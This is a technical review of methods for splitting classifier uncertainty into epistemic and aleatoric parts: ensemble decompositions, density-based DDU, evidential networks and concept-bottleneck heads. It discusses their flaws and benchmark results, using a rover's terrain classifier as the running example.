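One such property is that epistemic uncertainty should be highest under complete ignorance. Statisticians commonly represent ignorance with a uniform distribution, which here means a very large ensemble whose members give "smooth" every probability between 0 and 1 equally often. Yet the decomposition classes 72% of this ensemble's total uncertainty as aleatoric and only 28% as epistemic. The epistemic share reaches 100% when half of the members are certain of smooth ground and half are certain of a crater edge. That second ensemble arguably reflects more knowledge, because it rules out every intermediate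 probability. Wimmer and colleagues conclude that mutual information measures conflict rather than ignorance.

They also want the estimate to depend on how widely the predictions spread, not on where they lie, and object that mutual information depends on both. Suppose the probabilities of "smooth" are spread evenly from 0.30 to 0.70 in one ensemble and from 0.45 to 0.85 in another. The ranges are equally wide, but the paper gives a mutual information of 0.04 bits for the first and 0.08 bits for the second. Working out the integrals gives about 0.039 and 0.043 bits, so the objection holds in principle, but the difference is much smaller than the paper's figures suggest.

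Mutual information has to rise when the members' predictions move apart around an unchanged average, so the paper's further objection that it can fail to rise seems to be mistaken. The total uncertainty depends only on the average, so it doesn't change, while the mean entropy of the members falls because entropy is a concave function. Mutual information is the difference between the two, so it rises. In the table, the epistemic estimate goes from 0 to 0.368 to 0.693 as the members move from agreement at 0.5 to 0.9 against 0.1 and then to 1 against 0. The paper's example changes the average from 0.70 to 0.50, so it doesn't test this property. *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (Grünefeld, Frellsen and Hardmeier, 2026) repeats the objection.

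The most serious objection is to treating total uncertainty as the sum of epistemic and aleatoric parts. Before a network has seen any data, total and epistemic uncertainty should both be at their maximum. If the two share a scale and the aleatoric part is the difference between them, it must then be zero, however noisy the data are. In practice the aleatoric estimate is computed from the members' predictions, so it is only as good as they are. Wimmer and colleagues trained classifiers on between 1% and 100% of two image collections. The noise in the data didn't change, and they expected the aleatoric estimate to approach a constant from below. In three of four settings it started high and fell as the training set grew. An engineer who trusted the early estimates would have attributed uncertainty to ambiguous images when it came partly from a shortage of data.

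### Variance, one label at a time

In *Label-wise Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification*, Sale, Hofman and colleagues (2024), a group that includes several of the same researchers, replace entropy with variance. Variance makes no sense for a list of unordered terrain classes, but it does for a single yes-or-no question, such as whether the ground is smooth. So they treat each class $c$ as a separate question with the answer 0 or 1:

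$$\underbrace{q_c(1-q_c)}_{\text{total}} \;=\; \underbrace{\frac1N\sum_i p_{i,c}(1-p_{i,c})}_{\text{aleatoric}} \;+\; \underbrace{\frac1N\sum_i (p_{i,c}-q_c)^2}_{\text{epistemic}}$$

For the two members that give "smooth" probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the total variance is 0.25, of which 0.09 is aleatoric and 0.16 epistemic. The epistemic share is therefore 64%, compared with 53% when uncertainty is measured with entropy. Because the share depends on the measure, it means little unless the reader knows which one was used. Summing the aleatoric and epistemic values over all classes gives one pair of estimates per image.

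The epistemic part is now the variance of the members' probabilities, so shifting all of them by the same amount leaves it unchanged. Ensembles spread uniformly over 0.30–0.70 and 0.45–0.85 both get 0.013. Ignorance still doesn't get the highest value, because a uniform spread from 0 to 1 has a variance of 0.083, while an ensemble with half its members certain of one answer and half certain of the other has 0.25. Hüllermeier and Waegeman pointed out this weakness in 2019, and Sale and colleagues claim that ignorance gets the highest value for total uncertainty, but not for the epistemic part. Grünefeld and colleagues overstate the case when they write that the label-wise variance decomposition avoids all the violations.

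Sale and colleagues also apply the label-wise idea to entropy, and they list among the properties of this version that it rises under spreading. With two classes, label-wise entropy is twice ordinary entropy, so their theorem contradicts the earlier claim about mutual information.

Splitting uncertainty by label is useful in practice, whichever measure is used. In a medical scan that Sale and colleagues discuss, the epistemic estimate was negligible for melanoma but high for lung cancer and lymphoma, so a doctor could label more examples of those two diseases and no more of melanoma. For the rover, doubt about whether the ground is the inside of a crater matters more than doubt about whether it is bumpy.

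Variance and entropy work about equally well for detecting unfamiliar images. When ensembles of five networks trained on pictures of clothing had to detect handwritten digits, Sale and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.882 with variance and 0.895 with mutual information, the entropy-based measure. For networks trained on the CIFAR10 photographs and tested on house numbers, the values are 0.761 and 0.760.

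### In defence of entropy

In *Subjective Risk Decomposition*, Alamri, Caprio and Brown (2026) object to judging uncertainty measures by lists of properties. On their account, one first chooses a loss, which is a penalty for wrong probabilities, and the measures follow from it. Squared error leads to the variance terms. Log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability given to the actual label, leads to the entropy terms. The two sets of terms disagree about an image because their losses penalise the same mistakes differently.

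Mutual information's sensitivity to location, one of the objections to it, can be useful. Suppose two members give the inside of a crater probabilities of 0.50 and 0.60, and another two give it 0.01 and 0.11. Both pairs have a variance of 0.0025, but their mutual information is 0.005 and 0.026 nats, respectively. The second pair disagrees about whether a crater is a remote possibility or a realistic one, which a vehicle that must avoid craters has good reason to treat as the larger disagreement. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) derives an approximation that explains the gap. Mutual information is roughly the sum, over the classes, of each class's variance divided by twice its average probability. Dividing by the average probability gives extra weight to disagreement about rare classes.

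The derivation also adds a term that an ensemble can't compute. Draw a label from a randomly chosen member, and charge the negative logarithm of the probability that the true distribution $t$ gives to that label. Alamri and colleagues show that the average charge is

$$\sum_c q_c\ln\frac{q_c}{t_c} \;+\; \text{epistemic} \;+\; \text{aleatoric}$$

The last two terms are familiar. The first, called bias, is the divergence of the averaged prediction from the truth, which the usual "total" uncertainty leaves out.

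They also argue that what counts as "epistemic" depends on what one deploys. If the rover will run one network picked from the ensemble, disagreement measures the risk of picking a bad one. If it acts on the averaged prediction, the same disagreement is part of that prediction's entropy.

The defence explains why log loss produces these terms and refutes the idea that variance is right and entropy wrong, but the aleatoric estimate still depends just as much on poorly trained members. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) takes the more moderate position that the information-theoretic quantities can be poor estimators of what people think they measure and still help in choosing which data to collect.

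### Pairs of values that a small ensemble can't produce

Christensen and colleagues showed in September 2026 that the two estimates can't vary freely when the ensemble has a finite number of members, though everything above assumes they can.

In an unlimited ensemble where 95% of the members assign probability 1 to smooth ground and 5% assign probability 1 to a crater edge, the average prediction is (0.95, 0.05) and the total uncertainty is 0.199 nats, all of it epistemic. An ensemble of two can't reproduce this. If each member assigns probability 1 to one class, the epistemic estimate is 0 when they agree and 0.693 nats when they disagree. To average (0.95, 0.05) with as little aleatoric uncertainty as possible, one member has to predict (1, 0) and the other (0.90, 0.10). Then 0.163 of the 0.199 nats counts as aleatoric, whereas none did in the unlimited ensemble.

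The same construction works for $N$ members. All but one are certain, and the last one splits its probability between two classes as $(1-s, s)$. The aleatoric estimate is then the entropy of that single member divided by $N$:

$$\text{aleatoric} = -\frac1N\big[(1-s)\ln(1-s) + s\ln s\big] \;\le\; \frac{\ln 2}{N}$$

As $s$ runs from 0 to 1, the pair of estimates traces a curve. Other curves start from ensembles whose members already disagree, for instance with three certain of one class and two certain of the other. Together the curves bound an infeasible region, a set of pairs that an ensemble of unlimited size could produce but one with $N$ members can't. Aleatoric values in this region are at most $\ln(2)/N$, which is 0.347 nats for two members and 0.069 for ten.

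Near the origin, where both estimates are small, the edge forces the aleatoric estimate above the epistemic one. For two classes, the formula shows that with two members the epistemic estimate can exceed the aleatoric one only if the less likely class has an average probability of more than one third. With ten members, the threshold drops to about 2%. So if the average prediction of two networks is fairly confident, their uncertainty will look mostly aleatoric whatever its real cause.

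Christensen and colleagues prove that only isolated totals are possible when every member is certain, and that each curve stays within $\ln(2)/N$. For two classes, they also prove that the curves are the edge of the region. If two members are both undecided, shifting a little probability between them can lower their combined entropy without changing the average, so no such ensemble can lie on the edge. For three or more classes, the edge is a conjecture supported by simulations and by the predictions of trained networks. The rover has five classes, so its limit is likely but unproven.

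### Larger ensembles and larger networks

Christensen and colleagues then trained ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout models on CIFAR10 and on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. They kept three of the ten classes out of training and used images from those classes as OOD examples.

Adding members improved OOD detection with either estimate, and the epistemic share of the total rose. Some increase is expected from arithmetic alone, because each member pulls the average towards itself and a small ensemble therefore appears to disagree less than the population of networks it came from. The jackknife can largely correct this without extra forward passes by recomputing the estimate with each member left out in turn and extrapolating from the difference. After this correction, the average epistemic estimate was mostly flat once there were at least as many members as classes, so the extra members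 mainly removed a bias rather than uncovering more disagreement.

Increasing network size from about 4 million to about 41 million weights had the opposite effect, reducing the epistemic share to roughly 20% for the largest networks. Both estimates fell, while accuracy and OOD detection improved. The estimates therefore ranked images better even as they shrank, which is a problem for systems with a fixed alarm threshold. A rover that stopped whenever the epistemic estimate passed 0.1 nats would stop less often after an upgrade to a larger network, even if the new network had learned no more about astronauts.

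Part of the decline may be real, since the larger networks were also more accurate, but other work indicates that this explanation is incomplete. Christensen and colleagues report that Fellaji and Pennerath (2024), in *The Epistemic Uncertainty Hole*, found that epistemic estimates become small in large models even when training data are scarce, which is when they should be large. Kirsch (2025), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, proposes that a large network may behave like an average of many smaller networks inside it. Such averages differ from one another less than the smaller networks do. If each ensemble member were the average of four independent sub-networks, the variance between members would be a quarter of the variance between sub-networks. Kirsch's experiments with ensembles of ensembles and with wider networks are consistent with this.

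Christensen and colleagues suggest that the infeasible region is another contributing cause. Larger networks make more confident predictions, which cluster in the corner where the aleatoric estimate must be larger than the epistemic one. Adding members would ease this geometric limit but require more forward passes, and it would not change the averaging inside each network.

### When all members make the same mistake

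The members of an ensemble share their training images, architecture and training procedure, so they can also share errors. Suppose an astronaut's shadow falls across smooth ground, and every member assigns a probability of 0.97 to "crater edge" and 0.03 to "smooth". The epistemic estimate is 0 because the members agree, and the aleatoric estimate is only 0.135 nats. If careful labellers would call the ground smooth nine times out of ten, the bias term that Alamri and colleagues derived is 2.1 nats. This term is far larger than the other two, but it can't be computed without the true labels.

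Young built an artificial case in which ensemble members agree despite a known amount of epistemic uncertainty. A hidden coin decides whether the label in an unexplored region is 1 with probability 0.9 or 0.1, and the observed data never reveal which. In an ensemble that represented this uncertainty faithfully, half the members would predict 0.9 and half 0.1, as in the last row of the table above, giving a disagreement of 0.368 nats. When Young trained ensembles of eight small networks on this problem, their disagreement fell from 0.231 nats after 10 training steps to 0.00035 after 30,000. Every member converged on 0.5, the prediction that minimizes expected log loss, so the epistemic uncertainty appeared as aleatoric uncertainty.

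Young proves this collapse for predictors trained across many related problems, not for an ensemble trained once on a single set of images. The result is different but no more reassuring for a linear model with more weights than training examples, which is closer to the usual case. Disagreement on a new input then depends on the scale of the random initial weights, which the engineer chooses. Doubling that scale quadruples the variance on the same data.

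Neither result shows how often image ensembles fail in this way, and benchmarks on photographs are more encouraging. *probly* (Hofman, Damke and colleagues, 2026), a paper on a software package of the same name, compared uncertainty methods on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. A deep ensemble was clearly better than a single network at detecting OOD images that were very different from the training set. The single network was highly competitive at deciding which ordinary predictions to reject, so the ensemble's extra forward passes helped little on that task.

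## Separating the sources with a single network

An ensemble of ten networks needs ten forward passes per image, and a moving rover may have time for only one. A single network can provide separate estimates of epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty in three main ways. An engineer can measure how typical an image's features are of the training set, have the network output an amount of evidence for each class, or train a different component for each kind of uncertainty.

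### Density for epistemic uncertainty, entropy for aleatoric

Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty*, take both estimates from an ordinary image classifier. Their method, DDU, starts from the feature vector $z$, the list of numbers that the network computes from an image before its final layer turns them into class scores. After training, an engineer runs the training images through the network once more and computes the mean $m_c$ and covariance $\Sigma_c$ of the feature vectors in each class $c$. These define one normal distribution $\mathcal N$ per class. The density at a new image's features is then

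$$q(z) = \sum_c \pi_c\,\mathcal N(z;\, m_c, \Sigma_c)$$

where $\pi_c$ is the share of training images in class $c$. A low density means that few training images have similar features, and DDU treats this as epistemic uncertainty. The Mahalanobis distance in ALICE rests on a similar idea. For aleatoric uncertainty, DDU uses the entropy of the softmax output.

The density is read first because it determines whether the entropy is meaningful. A high density means the image is familiar, and the entropy then indicates whether it is ambiguous. Aleatoric uncertainty describes how labels vary among images that the training distribution can produce, so the entropy is meaningless when the density is low. For example, a crater rim should have high density and high entropy, while an astronaut should have low density and could have any entropy.

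The entropy of a single network's prediction can't measure both aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. In the last section's table, two networks that agree on (0.5, 0.5) have the same total uncertainty as two that predict (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9). If the first case is a crater rim and the second an unfamiliar view, each network alone has an entropy of 0.693 nats for the rim but only 0.325 for the unfamiliar view, so it would look more certain about the image it knows less about. Mukhoti and colleagues prove more generally that if two images have equal total uncertainty but an ensemble disagrees more about one of them, at least one member has lower entropy on that image than on the other.

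Density can't measure both epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty either. Bayes' rule can be used to compute class probabilities from the normal distributions, but the distributions that best describe the features usually don't give the best-calibrated probabilities. In an artificial data set with three classes and 4% label noise, the probabilities computed this way showed no aleatoric uncertainty for an ambiguous point.

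Mukhoti and colleagues tested softmax entropy and density on handwritten digits, some of them ambiguous, with pictures of clothing as the OOD images. Softmax entropy separated the clear digits from the ambiguous ones but varied widely on the clothing. Density separated digits from clothing but not clear digits from ambiguous ones.

The difference affected accuracy when the two measures were used to select which digits to label next, from a pool with 60 ambiguous digits for every clear one. Selecting by low density produced a classifier with 70% accuracy after 240 labels. Selecting by softmax entropy never raised accuracy much above 50%, presumably because it kept picking ambiguous digits.

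### Feature collapse

Training rewards a classifier only for features that help tell its classes apart. Features of slope and texture may be enough to sort empty terrain, so the network might give an astronaut on smooth ground almost the same feature vector as smooth ground alone. Researchers call this feature collapse. The density is then high and the entropy is low, so the rover gets no warning from either estimate. A better density estimator wouldn't help, because the features no longer contain the information needed to detect the astronaut.

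The usual remedy is to make distances between feature vectors follow distances between images. For any two images $x_1$ and $x_2$ with feature vectors $z_1$ and $z_2$, the network should satisfy

$$K_L\, d(x_1,x_2) \;\le\; d(z_1,z_2) \;\le\; K_U\, d(x_1,x_2)$$

for some positive constants $K_L$ and $K_U$. The lower bound keeps different images from receiving the same features. The upper bound keeps a tiny change in the image from causing a large jump in the features.

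DDU encourages this with residual connections and spectral normalisation. A residual connection adds a layer's input to its output, so that the layer computes $x + g(x)$. Spectral normalisation limits how much $g$ can stretch distances. If $g$ multiplies any distance by at most 0.5, the whole layer multiplies it by between 0.5 and 1.5, so two different inputs can't produce the same output.

This guarantee weakens with depth, since ten such layers could still shrink a distance to a thousandth of its length. It also depends on how one measures the distance between images. If one compares pixels, a small astronaut in the background hardly changes the image, while a slight change in brightness alters every pixel. The remedy makes collapse less likely but doesn't rule it out.

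Experiments by Mukhoti and colleagues suggest that it helps. A network with both ingredients gave digits and clothing clearly different densities, while the densities overlapped in two older architectures that had neither. They also tested ImageNet-O, a set of photographs that are hard for ImageNet classifiers to recognise as unfamiliar. With a residual network, DDU had an AUROC of 0.59, compared with 0.55 for the mutual information of a three-network ensemble. With VGG-16, which has no residual connections, DDU fell to 0.52 and the ensemble had 0.57. All four values are close to chance, so their ranking is more informative than their size.

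### Evidence for each class

Because softmax can't show that an image scores low for every class, an evidential network has a different final layer, which outputs a non-negative amount of evidence $e_k$ for each of the $K$ classes. Jeong, Kaplan and colleagues (2026), in *Visualizing Uncertainty*, who use such networks to draw maps of uncertainty, compute the other quantities from this evidence:

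$$\alpha_k = e_k + 1, \qquad S = \sum_k \alpha_k, \qquad p_k = \frac{\alpha_k}{S}, \qquad b_k = \frac{e_k}{S}, \qquad u = \frac{K}{S}$$

The $\alpha_k$ are the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution, a distribution over lists of class probabilities. It serves as the middle factor, $p(\mu \mid X, \theta)$, in Malinin and Gales's three-way scheme. The distribution is uniform when there is no evidence and concentrates around the prediction $p$ when there is a lot.

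The belief mass $b_k$ is the share of support for class $k$. The remainder, $u$, is called vacuity and measures lack of evidence. Dissonance measures conflict between classes and is high when their belief masses are large and similar. With two classes, dissonance equals twice the smaller belief mass.

| Evidence (smooth, edge) | Prediction | Vacuity | Dissonance |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0.5, 0.5) | 1 | 0 |
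| (4, 4) | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| (49, 49) | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.02 | 0.98 |
| (98, 0) | (0.99, 0.01) | 0.02 | 0 |

With evidence (0, 0), $S$ is 2 and the vacuity is 2/2 = 1. With evidence (49, 49), $S$ is 100, so the vacuity is 2/100 = 0.02 and each belief mass is 0.49. A softmax would output (0.5, 0.5) in both cases. The vacuity and belief masses suggest an astronaut in the first case and a crater rim in the second, and the network needs only one forward pass to distinguish them.

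However, vacuity and dissonance can't vary independently, because the belief masses and the vacuity add up to 1, and dissonance can't exceed the sum of the belief masses. If the vacuity is 0.9, the dissonance is at most 0.1, however ambiguous the image is. This makes some sense, since there is little evidence to conflict. But low dissonance shows that an image is clear only if the vacuity is also low.

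### What the training loss rewards

For a coin, "evidence" can be a count of relevant examples, as the word suggests. Someone who starts with a uniform Dirichlet distribution and sees 49 heads and 49 tails ends up with $\alpha = (50, 50)$. For an image, the network learns to output whatever evidence gives a low training loss, without counting examples. The training images have labels but no target for the amount of evidence.

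One common loss is the expected squared error of a list of probabilities drawn from the Dirichlet distribution. For an image that is smooth ground half the time and a crater edge half the time, and for a prediction of (0.5, 0.5), it works out to

$$\frac12 + \frac{1}{2(S+1)}$$

The loss is 0.667 with no evidence and 0.505 with evidence (49, 49). More evidence always lowers the loss, even if the training set contains only two such images. The log loss of the prediction is 0.693 in both cases, so it does not favor either.

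Engineers usually add a penalty that pulls evidence back towards zero, but this doesn't turn the evidence into a count. Suppose the training set contains 10 identical views of a crater rim, half labelled "smooth" and half "edge". The penalty applies to each image, so the total loss on these views is 10 times some function of the evidence. With 10,000 such views, it is 10,000 times the same function, so the same amount of evidence minimises it. A network flexible enough to fit these views separately from the rest would therefore assign them the same vacuity in both cases, which would depend on the penalty's weight. Counting the views would give a vacuity of 0.17 for 10 views and 0.0002 for 10,000.

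Hofman and colleagues cite three critiques that question whether evidential networks represent epistemic uncertainty faithfully, including *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation* (Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2022). A defender could reply that vacuity can be a useful warning even if it isn't a count. If the final layer outputs evidence only when the features match a known class, an image whose features match no known class will get a high vacuity. Whether this happens has to be tested, and feature collapse would prevent it here too.

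### Density and evidence on the same benchmark

Hofman and colleagues compared these methods on CIFAR10 and ImageNet. EDL is the standard evidential network. PostNet is a variant that derives its evidence from the density of the features, which ties the evidence more closely to the training data. The table gives AUROC values for distinguishing in-distribution images from near-OOD images, which resemble the training classes, and from far-OOD images, which look very different.

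| Method | CIFAR10, near | CIFAR10, far | ImageNet, near | ImageNet, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.872 | 0.912 | 0.777 | 0.779 |
| DDU | 0.899 | 0.935 | 0.681 | 0.798 |
| EDL | 0.861 | 0.890 | 0.735 | 0.743 |
| PostNet | 0.837 | 0.887 | 0.547 | 0.564 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.901 | 0.928 | 0.783 | 0.820 |

On CIFAR10, DDU is about as good as the ensemble, but on ImageNet it detects near-OOD images worse than an ordinary network does. Part of the reason may be that ImageNet has too few images to determine a full covariance matrix for each class. It has at most 1,300 training images per class, while the ResNet-50 in this test produces 2,048 features per image. The rover would have the same problem with its few dozen images of hills, so DDU's estimate would be least reliable for the class that the network has learned worst. Hofman and colleagues also started from standard pretrained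 weights, and brief further training may not undo an existing collapse.

The evidential networks do worse than the ordinary network in every column. EDL's deficit on CIFAR10 is small, and on the far-OOD images it could be due to chance. The number of classes may contribute to the deficit on ImageNet. To predict a class with a probability of 0.9, a network needs an evidence of 35 for that class when there are five classes and 8,990 when there are 1,000, because every class adds 1 to $S$. A five-class terrain classifier would avoid that difficulty, but these results give no reason to choose an evidential network for it.

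### A separate component for each source

DDU derives both uncertainty estimates from one feature vector, and an evidential network derives both from one list of evidence. *Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic–Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition* (Mukherjee, Bailleux and colleagues, 2026) instead assigns each source of uncertainty to its own component and trains the components on different targets. The paper tests its model, CREDENCE, only on text, so the results are at best indirect evidence about perception.

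A concept bottleneck model predicts concepts that people can understand, and then predicts the label from those concepts alone. For restaurant reviews, the concepts are the quality of the food, the service, the ambiance and the noise level. A terrain classifier might use the presence of a rim, a steep slope or a sharp shadow.

CREDENCE runs the text once through a large pretrained encoder, whose weights are frozen in the main version. Five small prediction heads each estimate the probability of every concept. The heads differ in capacity and dropout rate so that they don't all learn the same function. If they give "the service is good" probabilities of 0.6, 0.7, 0.7, 0.7 and 0.8, the model represents the concept by the interval from 0.6 to 0.8. This interval is a simple credal set, a set of probabilities that all count as plausible. The variance of the five values, here 0.004, is the estimate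 of epistemic uncertainty. A separate head, trained on the annotators' labels, estimates aleatoric uncertainty by predicting how ambiguous the concept is. The final classifier uses the average probability of each concept.

The paper's first test measures the Spearman correlation between the epistemic estimate and the model's errors. This correlation is 1 if the two quantities rank the examples identically and 0 if the rankings are unrelated. On the restaurant reviews, it was 0.29 with the encoder RoBERTa, compared with 0.19 for an ensemble of five complete concept bottleneck models. On comments labelled with 28 emotions, it was only 0.07. The estimate also depends on how the engineer varies the heads. When all five heads had the same configuration, the correlation on the reviews fell to 0.09.

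The second test compares the aleatoric estimate with the annotators' labels. On the reviews, the correlation was 0.79 for CREDENCE and 0.36 for the best competing method. The comparison is uneven because Mukherjee and colleagues trained the aleatoric head on these labels, which the competing methods couldn't access. Without such a head, CREDENCE also scored 0.36. A version that learned ambiguity from the concept labels alone, without information about the annotators, reached 0.52, which is probably a fairer measure of what the architecture contributes.

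It is also doubtful that this test measures disagreement. The paper correlates the estimate with the share of annotators who marked a concept as "unknown". If a review never mentions noise, all the annotators may choose "unknown", so the share is at its highest even though they agree completely. Annotators marked noise as unknown in about 76% of cases, and noise also has the highest correlation of any concept. The head may have learned mostly to detect missing information. That is useful, but it is different from detecting ambiguity like that of a crater rim, where the information is present and people read it differently.

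In the third test, Mukherjee and colleagues replaced the five most uncertain concepts with their correct values and measured how much the final predictions improved.

| Data | Highest epistemic estimates corrected | Highest aleatoric estimates corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Restaurant reviews | +6.4 points | +18.7 points |
| Film reviews | +2.1 points | +19.1 points |

They conclude that ambiguous concepts tend to decide the label, while the heads mostly disagree about rare cases that matter less. But the numbers are hard to interpret. The restaurant data have only four concepts, so correcting five would mean correcting them all, and both strategies should give the same result. The film reviews have 20 concepts, but their labels come from a language model, with no record of human disagreement, so it is unclear what the aleatoric head learned there. The results suggest that the two estimates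 pick out different concepts, but not that human ambiguity explains the larger gain.

In a companion paper, *Structural Separation of Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty across Supervised Latent Variable Models*, Mukherjee, Kloft and colleagues (2026) replace the disagreement among heads with a single epistemic head, which learns to predict the size of the model's error on each concept. They prove that the training signal for one kind of uncertainty never changes the weights of the head that estimates the other. The correlation between the two estimates was between 0.05 and 0.08 across five text data sets. It was this low partly because training includes a direct penalty on correlation. Without the penalty, it was between 0.12 and 0.23 in 24 runs on the restaurant reviews.

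The paper acknowledges that using separate weights for the two kinds of uncertainty doesn't guarantee that the outputs measure different things. If a concept is present in half of the views that look alike, the best possible prediction is 0.5, and its error is 0.5 whichever label is correct. A head that learns to predict errors will therefore give an ambiguous input a high "epistemic" value even when the model has nothing left to learn about it.

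Neither design is restricted to text. Applying either one to images would require concept labels and several annotators per image. CIFAR-10H, a data set that Hofman and colleagues describe, has about 51 human labels for each of 10,000 photographs. Those labels name whole objects, however, so the concept labels would have to come from elsewhere.

### Cost, retraining and blind spots

| Method | Cost per image | Training required | Main weakness |
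|---|---|---|---|
| DDU | One forward pass and one density per class | None for an existing classifier, but full retraining to add spectral normalisation | Feature collapse, and classes with few examples |
| Evidential network | One forward pass | New final layer and new loss | Vacuity need not reflect the amount of data |
| CREDENCE | 1.4 times that of an ordinary concept bottleneck model | Small heads only, but needs concept labels and several annotators | No tests on images or OOD inputs |

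DDU is the easiest method to try on a rover that already has a terrain classifier. An engineer can fit the normal distributions in one pass through the training images, then check whether objects known to be absent from those images get a low density. If they don't, the features have probably collapsed, and the network needs retraining.

All three designs depend on one set of features. If the rover's encoder maps an astronaut to the same features as smooth ground, DDU computes a high density, an evidential network outputs plenty of evidence for "smooth", and CREDENCE's five heads agree, since they all receive the same input. An ensemble requires extra forward passes, but its members learn their features separately, so a collapse in one network need not occur in the others, and their predictions may disagree.

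## Whether the separate estimates measure different things

Ensembles, density methods and evidential networks produce one output labeled aleatoric and another labeled epistemic, but the two may not behave differently. If both rise for a crater rim and both rise for an astronaut, they don't show which kind of uncertainty the rover faces. To check this, researchers need images whose uncertainty they know in advance, and photographs don't come with that information.

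### Stand-ins for the true uncertainty

The usual stand-in for aleatoric uncertainty is disagreement among people who label the same image. If 30 of 50 labellers call an image "smooth" and 20 call it "crater edge", the entropy of the votes is 0.673 nats. A good aleatoric estimate should be higher for this image than for one that all 50 call "smooth".

A small number of votes gives a noisy estimate of how ambiguous a view is. If one careful labeller in ten would call a view "crater edge" and the rest would call it "smooth", five labellers will all say "smooth" 59% of the time, and the view will then look as unambiguous as empty ground. Labellers may also disagree because some of them don't know the answer, for example when naming a dog's breed. That is arguably epistemic uncertainty on their part, but Hofman and colleagues take the learner's point of view and treat labelling as part of the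 process that generates the data.

To test an epistemic estimate, researchers often leave some classes out of training and check whether the estimate is higher for images of those classes. They can also shrink the training set, which should raise the epistemic estimate without changing the aleatoric one. When Wimmer and colleagues did this in the experiments described earlier, the aleatoric estimate usually rose too. An easier option is to alter ordinary images with noise, blur or contrast changes and treat the results as OOD.

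Active learning, in which an engineer repeatedly uses an estimate to choose the next images to label, is a more practical test. If the epistemic estimate measures the uncertainty that more data would remove, choosing images with it should improve the network fastest.

Artificial data avoid the need for stand-ins. Alamri and colleagues describe a benchmark from *A Unified Risk View of Uncertainty* (Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues, 2026) that takes its inputs from real data tables, such as measurements of airfoil noise, but generates the values to predict from a known random process. The true uncertainties can therefore be calculated. The benchmark covers only the prediction of numbers, so it can't show how an image classifier behaves.

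### What a clean separation would show

Two estimates are cleanly separated if each responds only to its own source of uncertainty. Ambiguous but familiar images should raise only the aleatoric estimate, and a shortage of training images should raise only the epistemic one. Images from a class the network wasn't trained on are less informative about the aleatoric estimate, because it has no correct value for them. For example, every labeller would recognise an astronaut, but "astronaut" isn't one of the classes the network can choose.

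Many papers report the rank correlation between the epistemic and aleatoric estimates. If it is near 1, the second estimate adds little information. A low correlation doesn't prove that the estimates separate the two sources of uncertainty, since it would also be low if one estimate were random noise. Each estimate therefore also has to do well on its own task.

Corrupted images are a poor test of whether the two estimates measure different things, because corruption can change both kinds of uncertainty. Heavy pixelation makes a crater rim look unlike the training images, but it also erases the edge that distinguished the rim from smooth ground. People who saw only the pixelated image would disagree more about what it shows, so its aleatoric uncertainty is higher too. A correct aleatoric estimate should therefore rise, which the benchmark will count as detecting an OOD image. The two estimates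 can also correlate on such images without either being wrong.

A fairer test would make images unfamiliar without removing information. For example, inverting the colours leaves every detail recoverable, whereas strong blur does not. Researchers could also have people label the altered images and keep only the alterations that don't change how much people disagree.

### Nineteen methods on ImageNet and CIFAR-10

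In *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (2024), Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh reimplemented nineteen methods and compared them on thirteen tasks. They ran all the methods on CIFAR-10 and all but one on ImageNet, where they trained each method for 50 epochs starting from a pretrained ResNet-50. They repeated every run with five random seeds.

Twelve of the methods, including ensembles, Monte Carlo dropout and evidential networks, produce a spread of predictions, which lets the entropy decomposition split their uncertainty into aleatoric and epistemic parts. The rank correlation between the two parts was between 0.78 and 0.99 for all twelve methods on ImageNet, and at least 0.88 for eleven of them on CIFAR-10. If the values were normally distributed, the two estimates would agree about which of two random images is more uncertain roughly 79% of the time at a correlation of 0.78, and about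 96% of the time at 0.99.

A decomposition based on Bregman divergences, a family of distance-like measures that includes squared error, gave similar results, so the entropy formula isn't the only cause of the correlations between the estimates. Artificially adding more epistemic uncertainty to the data didn't lower the correlations much.

Mucsányi and colleagues then dropped the requirement that both estimates come from one decomposition. For each method that produces a spread of predictions, they tried up to fourteen ways of turning that spread into a single number and kept the one that scored best on each task.

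| Task on ImageNet | Best method | Worst method |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting mildly corrupted images | Mahalanobis distance | DDU |
| Matching the entropy of labellers' votes | EDL | Mahalanobis distance |
| Ranking correct predictions above errors | EDL | Mahalanobis distance |
| Keeping accuracy high by rejecting doubtful images | Deep ensemble | Mahalanobis distance |

The Mahalanobis method did best on corrupted images, but it was the only method that had trained on corruptions of exactly the severity used in the test, and its advantage disappeared at the next severity level. DDU, which uses a similar density of features without that training, came last with an AUROC of 0.675. Disagreement among predictions was often not the best score for this task, even for methods that compute it.

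The objection about lost information also applies to these OOD images. The corruption was strong enough to reduce accuracy by 27%, and some of that drop may come from images that became ambiguous. The high correlations between the paired estimates don't depend on the corrupted images, so that result is more reliable.

On the aleatoric task, almost all the methods had a rank correlation of between 0.37 and 0.46 with the labellers' votes. Many images have identical votes, so even a perfect estimate couldn't reach 1, and the highest possible correlation is unknown. The evidential network EDL did best on this task and on ranking errors, which seems to contradict its poor results in the previous section. Part of the difference is that EDL ranks its own errors well but makes more of them, so it loses its lead once the measure includes accuracy, as in the last row of the table. Hofman and colleagues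 also used a measure that includes accuracy, and found that both evidential networks did worse than an ordinary one.

### Tests on segmentation, held-out classes and active learning

Segmentation labels every pixel, so a network can be uncertain about an object's outline while being sure the object is there. Kahl, Lüth and colleagues (2024) presented *ValUES*, a framework for testing uncertainty in segmentation. According to Christensen and colleagues, *ValUES* found that a separation achieved on simulated data did not consistently carry over to real data, and that epistemic measures could also pick up disagreement among annotators, which is supposed to be aleatoric. For the rover, a pair of estimates that works on rendered craters may therefore not work on photographs.

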